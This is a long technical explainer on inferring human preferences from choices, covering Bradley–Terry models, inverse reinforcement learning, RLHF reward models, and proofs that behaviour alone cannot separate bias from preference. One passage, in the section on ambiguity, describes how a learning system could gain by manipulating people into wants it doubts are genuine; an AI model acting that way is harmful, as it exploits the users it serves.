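# Using learned models of human choice to infer what users want

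## How utilities are inferred from choices

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they choose. Economists have inferred wants from choices since Paul Samuelson's work on revealed preference in the 1930s, and the practice is now common in AI. A video platform learns from clicks, a household robot from a demonstration, and the developer of a language model from raters who pick the better of two answers. The recorded choices don't show how much the person wanted each option, so inferring this requires an assumption about how people choose. The conclusion can depend entirely on that assumption.

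*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after one guest has eaten nearly all of them. If guests eat what they enjoy, the empty bowl is a sign that this guest wants more. But people also eat chips simply because they are within reach, and then the guest may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. The behaviour is the same in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the right response may also depend on the food, since someone who empties a bowl of salad might be glad of a refill.

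A person's *utility* for an option is a number that measures how much the person wants it. Utility is latent, meaning that nobody can measure it directly, so an observer has to infer it. "Preference" here means this latent quantity, never the observed choice. Researchers usually call the same quantity *reward* when the options are states, actions or outputs of an AI system. A *choice model* is a rule that gives the probability of each choice, given the available options and the person's utilities. One host might refill a guest's bowl and another remove it, even though they agree on every fact about the evening, because they use different choice models.

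Choices can depart from utilities at random or systematically. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee will order coffee on some mornings through inattention. This error is random, so over enough mornings they will still order tea more often. A systematic departure of choices from utilities is called a *bias*. If the same person always orders whatever is listed first on the menu, and that is coffee, their choices will suggest that they prefer coffee, and observing more mornings will only make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

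### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard choice model in AI allows for random error and leaves bias out. It takes its name from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. For two options A and B, with utilities u(A) and u(B), the probability that the person picks A is

P(A) = exp(β·u(A)) / (exp(β·u(A)) + exp(β·u(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives an equivalent form in which only the utility gap, u(A) − u(B), appears:

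P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·gap))

The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher utility. At β = 0, they pick either option with equal probability. As β grows, they pick the better option more often, and in the limit they always do. With β at 1, they pick the better option 73% of the time when the ut_ility gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and more than 99% when it is 5. Mistakes are therefore common when the options are nearly equal and rare when one is far better. The Elo system in chess converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning in the same way.

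With n options the rule becomes

P(i) = exp(β·u(i)) / (exp(β·u(1)) + … + exp(β·u(n)))

The sum in the denominator is the same for every option, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another. The odds of A over B are therefore exp(β·gap), whatever other options are available. If a café adds juice to its menu, tea and coffee both lose some customers, but the ratio between them should stay the same. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this property an axiom in 1959. It is a strong assumption, because people show context effects, in which a third option can change how they choose between the other two. The same formula also covers rankings. In the Plackett–Luce model, a person ranks a list by choosing the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes this model as the generalisation of Bradley–Terry to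 several responses.

Random utility models, which economists and psychologists developed over the twentieth century, offer one explanation for why choices follow this curve. They assume that a person picks the option with the highest value at the moment of choice, and that this value is the option's utility plus random noise. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, trace the different models to different assumptions about the noise. Independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, gives exactly the formula above, with β as the inverse of the noise's spread. Gaussian noise, which Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, gives the probit model, whose curve looks much the same when there are two options.

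Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula differently. They suppose that a person settles for options that are good enough, so that on average the choice falls within some margin ε of the best. Among all the patterns of choice that meet this condition, they take the one with maximum entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. This again gives the exponential rule, with a lower β for a person who tolerates a larger margin. Both derivations show what an analyst has to believe about a person to use the formula, but neither is evidence that people behave this way.

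### Choices that take many steps

Often the observed behaviour is a course of action: a walk across a room, or a drive to work. A choice model for sequences is called a *planner*, since it maps a reward function to behaviour. The usual planner applies the Bradley–Terry rule to action values. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that a person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The probability of the action is

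P(a in s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(β·Q(s, a′)) over every available action a′)

A person who acts this way is *Boltzmann-rational*. If each action depends only on the current state, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A common variant treats the entire path as a single choice, with probability proportional to exp(β × total reward of the path).

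The denominator includes everything the person could have done but did not, and these alternatives affect what an observer can infer from the choice. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which a robot has to reach a goal and may cross a rug on the way. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, the answer gives information about the rug but not the goal. If the person demonstrates a path, the alternatives include all the paths that never reach the goal, so the demonstration is also evidence that the goal matters. The same reasoning applies to behaviour that hardly looks like choosing. Someone who switches a robot off has in effect chosen for it to stop rather than continue with what it was about to do. In such cases the observer has to guess what the alternatives were, and a wrong guess distorts the inference.

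### From a choice back to a utility

A choice model runs from utilities to choices. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(utilities given choice) ∝ P(choice given utilities) × P(utilities)

The last term is the *prior*, the observer's belief before seeing the choice. The term before it is the *likelihood*, which is the choice model read as a function of the utilities with the choice held fixed. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the updated belief.

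Suppose an observer knows that the utility gap between A and B is either +1 or −1, considers both equally likely, and takes β to be 1. The person chooses A, which has probability 0.73 if the gap is +1 and 0.27 if it is −1. Because the prior is even, the posterior for +1 is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. Suppose instead that the person chooses four times, picking A three times and B once. This sequence has likelihood 0.73³ × 0.27, or about 0.105, if the gap is +1, and 0.27³ × 0.73, or about 0.014, if it is −1. The posterior for +1 is then 0.88. The choice of B only cancels one choice of A, so the posterior is the same as it would be after two choices of A and none of B.

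All of this evidence came through the choice model. If the observer keeps the prior and the single choice of A, and changes only the assumption about how the person chooses, the answer can go anywhere:

| Assumed choice model | P(A) if gap is +1 | P(A) if gap is −1 | Posterior for +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Bradley–Terry, β = 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Takes whatever is listed first (here A) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
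| Impulse pulls against utility (β = −1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

An observer learns nothing about the preferences of someone who takes whatever is listed first. An impulsive person's choice can be evidence for the opposite of what it suggests, since a guest who keeps eating chips may prefer not to have them around. Without a model of how people choose, the observer cannot estimate how likely a choice would be under each possible preference, and so cannot update its prior. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) compares this inference to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and converting that delay into a distance requires a physical model of how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. The paper calls it an illusion that behavioural data can be interpreted without such a model.

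Bayes' rule does not favour the Bradley–Terry model over the others in the table. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this point for sequences of actions, where models of irrational and nearly rational people fit into the same framework and differ only in the likelihood they supply. However, it is often impossible to tell from choices alone which likelihood is right.

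### What the scale of a utility means

Even if people follow the Bradley–Terry model, their choices don't fully determine their utilities. Adding 10 to every utility changes no gap and hence no probability, so utilities have no natural zero. They also have no natural unit, because choices determine only the product of β and the utility gap. Suppose a person chooses A over B 75% of the time, in a record so long that sampling error is negligible. The odds are 3 to 1, so β × gap = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A careful person with a mild preference (β = 10, gap = 0.11) and a careless person with a strong one (β = 0.1, gap = 11) fit this record equally well.

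To deal with this, analysts fix the scale by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the weights in a person's reward function to be non-negative and sum to 1, after which sufficiently varied choices determine both the weights and the level of noise. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) fixes the endpoints of the utility scale so that β can measure how closely a decision-maker follows expected utility. If the analyst instead assumes the wrong value for β, the recovered rewards are too large or too small by a constant factor, an error that *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes for players in competitive games.

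For many purposes the missing unit doesn't matter. If the same person chooses C over D 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and β × gap is 2.20, twice the earlier figure. The second gap is then twice the first, whatever the value of β, provided β was the same on both occasions. If the person was tired or hurried when choosing between A and B, the two gaps could be equal, and a lower β could explain why those choices were less consistent. Comparisons between people have the same problem, since one person's β need not match another's.

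### Two pipelines and their purpose

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir replaced that assumption with the Boltzmann likelihood in 2007. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies their method as the earliest Bayesian version of IRL. The procedure starts with recorded demonstrations and a prior over candidate reward functions. For each candidate, the algorithm computes the action values Q, uses them to calculate how probable the recorded actions would have been, and raises or lowers the candidate's probability accordingly. Because there are infinitely many candidates,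 Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions and uses the functions it visits as a sample from the posterior, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. A robot or other system can then plan with the inferred reward.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies the likelihood to comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed it for tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. They asked contractors to compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and used about an hour of this feedback to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions.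 They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers and fit a *reward model*, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The second step is Bradley–Terry estimation, with this training loss for each comparison: −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the score and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). This is the *negative log-likelihood* of the rater's choice, a measure of how badly the model predicted it. The formula omits β because rescaling the scores has the same effect. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since raters make mistakes even when one clip is much better than the other. This adjustment corrects for random error but not for bias. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, in which models also learn from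 tasks with checkable answers.

With enough data, a system might predict people's choices very well without inferring their utilities. One reason to infer utilities anyway is that people make mistakes they would not want a system to copy. Research cited by Kleinberg et al. suggests that radiologists' errors may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. An algorithm that predicts what radiologists write will reproduce these errors, and more data will make it better at reproducing them. To do better than the person, a system needs to estimate what the person was trying to achieve and model how they fall short of it.

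The other reason is that circumstances change. A model that has learned which lane drivers choose on familiar roads provides little basis for predicting their choices on a new road, whereas a reward function that weighs speed against safety can still rank the options there. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". But mistakes transfer too. If the choice model treats a habit as something the driver wants, the system will keep following that habit on roads where the driver never had it.

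## How a wrong choice model turns a bias into a preference

### A decoy on the menu

Adding one option to a menu can make the Bradley–Terry model estimate a preference incorrectly. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, give the example of two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. A third trip is then added, identical to the London trip but without the coffee. Nobody has a reason to prefer it to London with coffee, but adding it raises the share who choose London with coffee to 40%. Psychologists call such an option a *decoy*.

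The example doesn't fix how the other 60% divide, so assume for illustration that Paris gets 55% and the decoy 5%. An analyst who treats the group as a single chooser with β = 1 finds the utility gap between Paris and London with coffee by taking the logarithm of the odds:

- without the decoy, ln(70/30) = 0.85
- with the decoy, ln(55/40) = 0.32

The estimated preference for Paris has fallen by more than half, although what people want hasn't changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 95% who avoid the decoy should still split 70 to 30, giving Paris 66.5% and London with coffee 28.5%. If the analyst pools the two menus, with the same number of choosers in each, the estimate is 0.58, which is wrong for both menus.

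A strong enough decoy can reverse the inferred preference. *On the estimation of discrete choice models to capture irrational customer behaviors* (2021) reports an experiment from a 2008 book by the psychologist Dan Ariely, in which people chose between subscriptions to *The Economist*. When they could choose a cheap web-only subscription or a more expensive one for print and web, 32% took print and web. That share rose to 84% when the menu also offered print alone at the same price as print and web together. The first menu implies a utility gap of 0.75 in favour of web-only, and the second a gap of at least 1.66 in favour of print and web. De Peuter and colleagues caution that context effects will not appear in every question an AI system puts to its users. But researchers have found them in people's choices between gambles and between products, in their visual judgements, and even in jays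 and honeybees. The effects also occur within individuals, so they do not just result from averaging over people with different tastes.

No random utility model can produce these shares. In these models, a person picks the option with the highest value, which is its utility plus noise. Whenever London with coffee has the highest value of the three trips, it would also have won against Paris alone, so adding a rival can lower its share but never raise it. Economists call this property *regularity*. It holds for any distribution of noise and any mixture of people, as long as the values of the old options don't depend on what else is on the menu. *A Random Attention Model* (2017) drops regularity by letting a new option change which of the others people notice. Violations are common. In one study that *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (2023) cites, 42% of subjects violated regularity.

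The analyst can fix the model by giving London with coffee a bonus d whenever the decoy, the inferior London trip, is on the menu. The choice then depends on the gap minus d. With d = 0.53, the three-trip menu gives a gap of 0.32 + 0.53 = 0.85, the same as the two-trip menu.

The analyst can estimate d only because people chose from both menus. The three-trip menu alone gives one equation with two unknowns, the gap and the bonus. A gap of 0.85 with a bonus of 0.53 satisfies it, but so does a gap of 0.32 with no bonus, or a gap of zero with a bonus of −0.32. The two-trip menu gives a second equation if the analyst assumes that choices from it are unbiased. If the two-trip menu were the biased one instead, and favoured Paris by 0.53, the true gap would be 0.32 and all the shares would be the same. The estimate also applies only to this decoy, although cognitive models can predict such effects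 from the attributes of the options.

### Biases in plans

The same error can occur when an observer infers a reward from a course of action. In 2021 most methods assumed that people are noisily rational, meaning that they follow the Boltzmann rule. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured what happens when that assumption is false. The experiments used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Inferring it from behaviour would require a choice model, and any mistake in that model would go undetected.

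To cover many biases in one framework, they began with the *Bellman update*, the standard calculation for planning ahead:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ given s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, P is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and r is the reward for that step. The sum runs over every next state s′. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. A rational planner repeats the update until the values stop changing, then takes the best action in each state. Chan and colleagues changed one part of the calculation at a time.

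| Bias | Part changed | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | the maximum | picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | P | treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | P | overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | r | compresses large gains and losses, and can weigh losses more heavily |
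| Extremal bias | the sum of present and future reward | cares about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Myopic discounting | γ | gives later rewards too little weight |
| Myopic planning | the number of updates | ignores everything more than h steps away |
| Hyperbolic discounting | the form of discounting | discounts steeply at first and gently later on |

Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. The main tests used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states each had an unknown reward with four possible values, which makes 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the observer applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from the behaviour or the choice model, not from the inference algorithm.

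The measure was *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer ends up giving to the true reward. An observer who learned nothing and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score ln 64, or 4.16. An observer certain of the true reward would score zero, and one confident in a wrong reward could score arbitrarily high.

When the simulated person had one of the systematic biases and the observer assumed Boltzmann noise with β = 10, the observer would have done better by keeping the prior. The harm from using the wrong choice model was much larger than the differences between one correctly modelled bias and another.

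Even a single choice can leave an observer worse off in this way. Take the impulsive person from the earlier example (β = −1), who picks the option they want less 73% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and assumes β = 1 will usually give the truth a probability of 0.27 after seeing the choice. The observer's average log loss is 1.04, compared with 0.69 for someone who ignored the choice. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a person in a grid can walk to a reward at the top or one at the bottom, but plans at most four steps ahead, and only the bottom reward is that close. The person goes to the bottom whatever the top reward is worth. An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, and so mistakes short-sightedness for a preference.

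An imperfect choice model can still avoid mistaking a bias for a preference. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. Confusing the two kinds of myopia also did less harm than ignoring myopia.

### How a bias can reveal a preference

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one, if the observer knows the bias. After 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer's log loss was lower than for a rational person. Optimism, at its most favourable strength, gave the best result. Many other strengths of these biases made inference worse, especially extreme ones.

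The explanation is that rational behaviour can be the same under many different rewards. *Mutual information* measures how much the behaviour reveals:

I(reward; behaviour) = H(reward) − H(reward given behaviour)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the behaviour, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. When the choice model is correct, the remaining uncertainty equals the average log loss, so no inference method can improve on the prior by more than the mutual information. If a person would act identically under every candidate reward, the mutual information is zero.

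Chan and colleagues prove that Boltzmann noise can be more informative than perfect rationality, using a choice between two actions, one worth nothing and the other worth a positive whole number. A rational person always takes the valuable action, so an observer never learns how valuable it is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1, 88% if it is worth 2 and 95% if it is worth 3. Given enough observations, the observer can therefore work out the value from the rate of mistakes, but only if they already know β.

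Their driving example does not depend on random mistakes. A simulated driver wants to keep up speed while merging into a lane with two slower cars. The observer knows everything about the driver's reward except the weight on speed, which has four possible values. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead does the same when the weight is low, but leaves the road to overtake the car in front when it is high.

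With four equally likely candidates, the prior has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. After watching the driver who plans seven steps ahead, the observer had a log loss of 1.383, so the observer had learned almost nothing from the drive. For the driver who plans three steps ahead, the log loss was 0.690, about what it would be if the observer had narrowed the four candidates to two. A second method, which returns a single estimate of the reward weights, gave a similar result. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver. This method had an advantage because its search began at the true weights.

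In all of these tests the observer knew how far ahead the driver planned. An observer who assumed the driver planned further ahead would need another explanation for the driver leaving the road, perhaps that the driver didn't care about staying on it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would be one way to make the bias known. Observers can't generally count on discovering the bias from behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that actions alone cannot reveal a fixed distortion in how a person perceives outcomes, one of several impossibility results about separating bias from preference.

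### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, showed that a small model error can cause a very large reward error, and gave conditions under which it does not. They measured model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the amount by which the model's average negative log-likelihood exceeds that of a perfect model, and reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

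Hong and colleagues give an example in which a small error in the choice model has disastrous results. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines the reward. When θ is near 1 the person wants high numbers, and when it is near 0 they want low ones. The observer assumes Boltzmann noise, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person wildly overvalues a tiny interval around one particular number, say 1. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0. Narrowing the interval can make the error in the model as small as one likes. Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions are continuous, such a case exists for any environment, assumed model and dataset.

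This construction puts the distortion exactly where the data happen to lie. It also relies on the number 1 having the highest probability density, even though the interval around it has very little total probability if the model error is small. So the person would hardly ever produce the dataset that misleads the observer.

The positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter, the curve must bend downward everywhere, at a rate of at least some constant c. It can then have only one peak. Under this condition, and assuming that the data single out one reward, Hong and colleagues prove that

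average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

Halving the model error therefore halves the limit on the reward error. The condition means that once an action becomes less likely as a reward grows, it never becomes more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple exception. In a grid of nine cells, going up from the centre is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The likelihood curve for that move then has two peaks, and a small error in the model can change which peak the observer takes as the true value of the parameter.

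They also derived upper limits on the model error for particular biases, but these can be very loose. Suppose a person's discount factor is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.98, in a grid with five actions and rewards of up to 3. The upper limit on the model error is then 1,200. Even a model that assumed the person picked among the five actions at random would have an error of at most ln 5, or about 1.6. Limits of this kind show that the error shrinks as the bias shrinks, but they don't give a useful guarantee for a bias of ordinary size.

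The experiments gave more practical support, because in three grids the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the model of the person. The simulated person in these grids either underestimated the chance of slipping or was short-sighted. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad and the observer has to infer where the pad is. Here the simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines would push them or had not finished learning the game.

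To test this with human data, Hong and colleagues collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these flights and used it to stand in for the true human. Then they blended the observer's model step by step from near-optimal play to the human policy, and the error in the inferred location fell as the model improved. The test was favourable because every step brought the model closer to the human policy and only one number was unknown. Researchers who refine a model of human choice can't be sure that each change improves it.

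Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They objected to comparing rewards by squared distance. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a large distance but changes no decision, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. They also criticised the assumption that the data single out one reward, which is usually false, and pointed out that Hong and colleagues had not established how often log-concavity holds. Skalse and Abate's own measure is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

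By this measure, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can lead to an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step leaves the best policy unchanged, because the additions cancel along any path, but only if the discount factor γ is correct. If the observer's discount factor differs from the person's by 0.01, a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′) acts as a real reward. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about where actions lead.

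These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, whereas Hong and colleagues measured average error for rewards with one unknown parameter. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the problem, provided the true reward remains among them. An observer who knows that a reward depends on a few features of the road can rule out an enormous Φ. A neural network that can represent almost any reward rules out fewer candidates, so the worst-case result is probably more relevant there.

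### Fitting the rationality parameter

Skalse and Abate identify one harmless error. If an observer knows a Boltzmann-rational person's policy exactly, a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which still ranks all policies correctly. In practice, observers see a limited number of choices, and β determines how strongly each one counts.

Suppose a person prefers A to B by 1. An observer's prior gives this a 90% probability and gives a preference for B by the same amount 10%. The person then picks B by mistake. With β = 1, the observer still gives the truth a probability of 77%. With β = 5, this falls to 6%, because the observer assumes the person would hardly ever make that mistake. Setting β too low does less harm, since the observer learns more slowly but can still be corrected.

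In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that overestimating a person's rationality level, β, did more harm than underestimating it. Many earlier systems had set β to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave a simulated person a known reward, collected feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. They did this with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback for each, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. They measured *regret*, the amount of true reward lost by acting on the inferred one. When the person was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and came close to matching the true β.

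A later test with a different inference method supports this advice. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of β and tested every pairing of true and assumed level. With few demonstrations, the learners did best when they assumed a lower β than the true one. Overall, slightly underestimating β was safer than overestimating it.

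Ghosal and colleagues also tried fitting β to people with systematic biases from Chan and colleagues' catalogue. The fitted value reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but made no difference for optimism. In most cases, an observer using the fitted value still did much worse than one with the correct model of the bias could.

They traced the contrast between myopia and optimism to how well a Boltzmann model can reproduce each bias. For myopic people, the best-fitting β was about the same whichever reward they were pursuing, so a value estimated during calibration also worked on new tasks. For optimists, it varied with the reward, and at some strengths of optimism no combination of reward and Boltzmann noise came close to their behaviour. Even a good fit could leave the observer unable to tell which reward was the true one, because when people were extremely myopic, the model matched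 their behaviour well under almost any reward.

A study with seven people had similar results. They gave demonstrations through an interface with slippery controls and answered simple comparisons. Fitting β improved inference from the demonstrations, where people made many mistakes, but not from the comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a robot that overrates people's demonstrations will ask for too many of them. Fitting β this way requires people to adopt a reward someone else gives them, which is easier when the reward depends on coloured squares on a grid than when it involves most things people care about.

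A fitted β helps when the person still usually chooses what they prefer and the observer has been trusting those choices too much, but it cannot help when a bias reverses most of the choices. Suppose someone prefers A but picks B 70% of the time. The odds imply that β × gap = −0.85, where a negative gap means a preference for B. Changing β rescales the inferred gap, but every positive β gives it the wrong sign. Calibrating β against a known reward would push it to zero, and the observer would then ignore the choices altogether. A negative β would give the right sign here, but it would also make the observer misread every choice the person got right.

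Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested this on language models. They took questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, paired a sound answer with a biased one for each, and simulated raters who chose sound and biased answers in a fixed ratio. They then trained a reward model on these labels and a language model on the reward. When biased and sound labels were equally common, a model trained with β = 1 gave the sound answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. When biased labels outnumbered sound ones by three to one, this fell to about 1.7%, and no other fixed β they tried did noticeably better. A quarter of the labels still favoured the sound answer, but the reward model scored the biased answer higher, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards the higher-scoring answers.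 Accuracy reached 67.6% when Horter and colleagues set β separately for each comparison, using another language model to judge which labels looked biased. Those judgments added information about the raters' mistakes that was not in the raters' choices.

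## Why choices alone cannot separate bias from preference

The corrections described so far all needed information that people's choices did not contain, such as which menu was free of bias or what reward a person had been told to pursue. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that no record of behaviour, however large, could replace this information. Even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not work out from this alone what the person wanted.

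### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe behaviour by a *policy* π, which gives the person's action in every state. A planner p turns a reward function R into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases. The observer knows π perfectly and looks for pairs of planner and reward that could have produced it, which means pairs that satisfy

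p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner produces π when given R. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any reward from behaviour alone.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help. If people were perfectly rational, an observer could learn more about their rewards by changing their environment. Someone who takes the only road to work reveals nothing about how much they value a quiet drive, but they may reveal it when a second road opens. Here the policy already specifies what the person would do in both situations, and it still doesn't separate their biases from their preferences.

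The potential harm is large. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does on the person's behalf, its regret is at least half the largest possible regret under some candidate reward, because the negative of every candidate is also a candidate. Suppose that under one reward the best policy scores 10 and the worst scores 0. A system whose policy scores 7 has a regret of 3, the gap between its score and the best one. If the person's true reward is the negative of that reward, the same policy scores -7 and the best possible score is 0, so the regret is 7. For any policy, the two regrets add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more.

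Consider a man who smokes every day and says he wants to quit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use a similar smoker to show that a model can predict behaviour well and still fail to identify what the person values. At least five pairs fit everything he does:

| Planner | Reward | What he wants |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to temptation | Health counts for more than cigarettes | To quit |
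| Fully rational | Cigarettes count for more than health | To smoke |
| Indifferent: produces this behaviour under any reward | Zero for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | To do exactly what he does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else |

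Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs *degenerate*. An observer can construct them for any behaviour, and they explain none of it. The smoker's remark about quitting doesn't rule out any of the five, because speaking is also behaviour. The rational smoker might say it to please his family. To treat the remark as evidence of his preferences, the observer has to assume that the smoker is sincere and knows what he wants.

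Even the two plausible explanations in the table lead to different policies. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Koszegi (2000) compared an economic model in which smokers rationally accept the future harm from addiction with one in which their preferences are inconsistent over time. Both models predict the forward-looking behaviour that economists had tested for. But in the second model, smokers also do themselves harm they would rather avoid, which a government should take into account. They estimated that the best tax on a pack of cigarettes was at least a dollar higher under the second model.

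The same ambiguity arises when a system influences the people it learns from. If a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product, they may now want it, or the advertisement may have pushed them into acting against what they want. Both explanations fit the sales. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system can gain by changing people even if it thinks the new want is probably not genuine. If that want would be very easy to satisfy, even a small chance that it is genuine can make the change worthwhile for the system.

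### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. A formal version measures an object's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. An observer can then give simpler pairs a higher prior probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit in the shortest program.

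Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs would be among the simplest. Any pair that explains the behaviour also contains it, since a short program can apply p to R and output π. No pair can therefore be much simpler than π itself. But a short program can also turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the greedy pair, it needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches π, and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. So for any pair (p, R) that fits,

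K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a small constant.

A similar argument applies to the opposite of any reward. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then plans as p does. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the two minus signs cancel, and its program is only a few characters longer or shorter. For example, if one pair describes a smoker who values his health but is bad at protecting it, another of almost the same length describes a smoker who wants to be ill but is bad at making himself ill.

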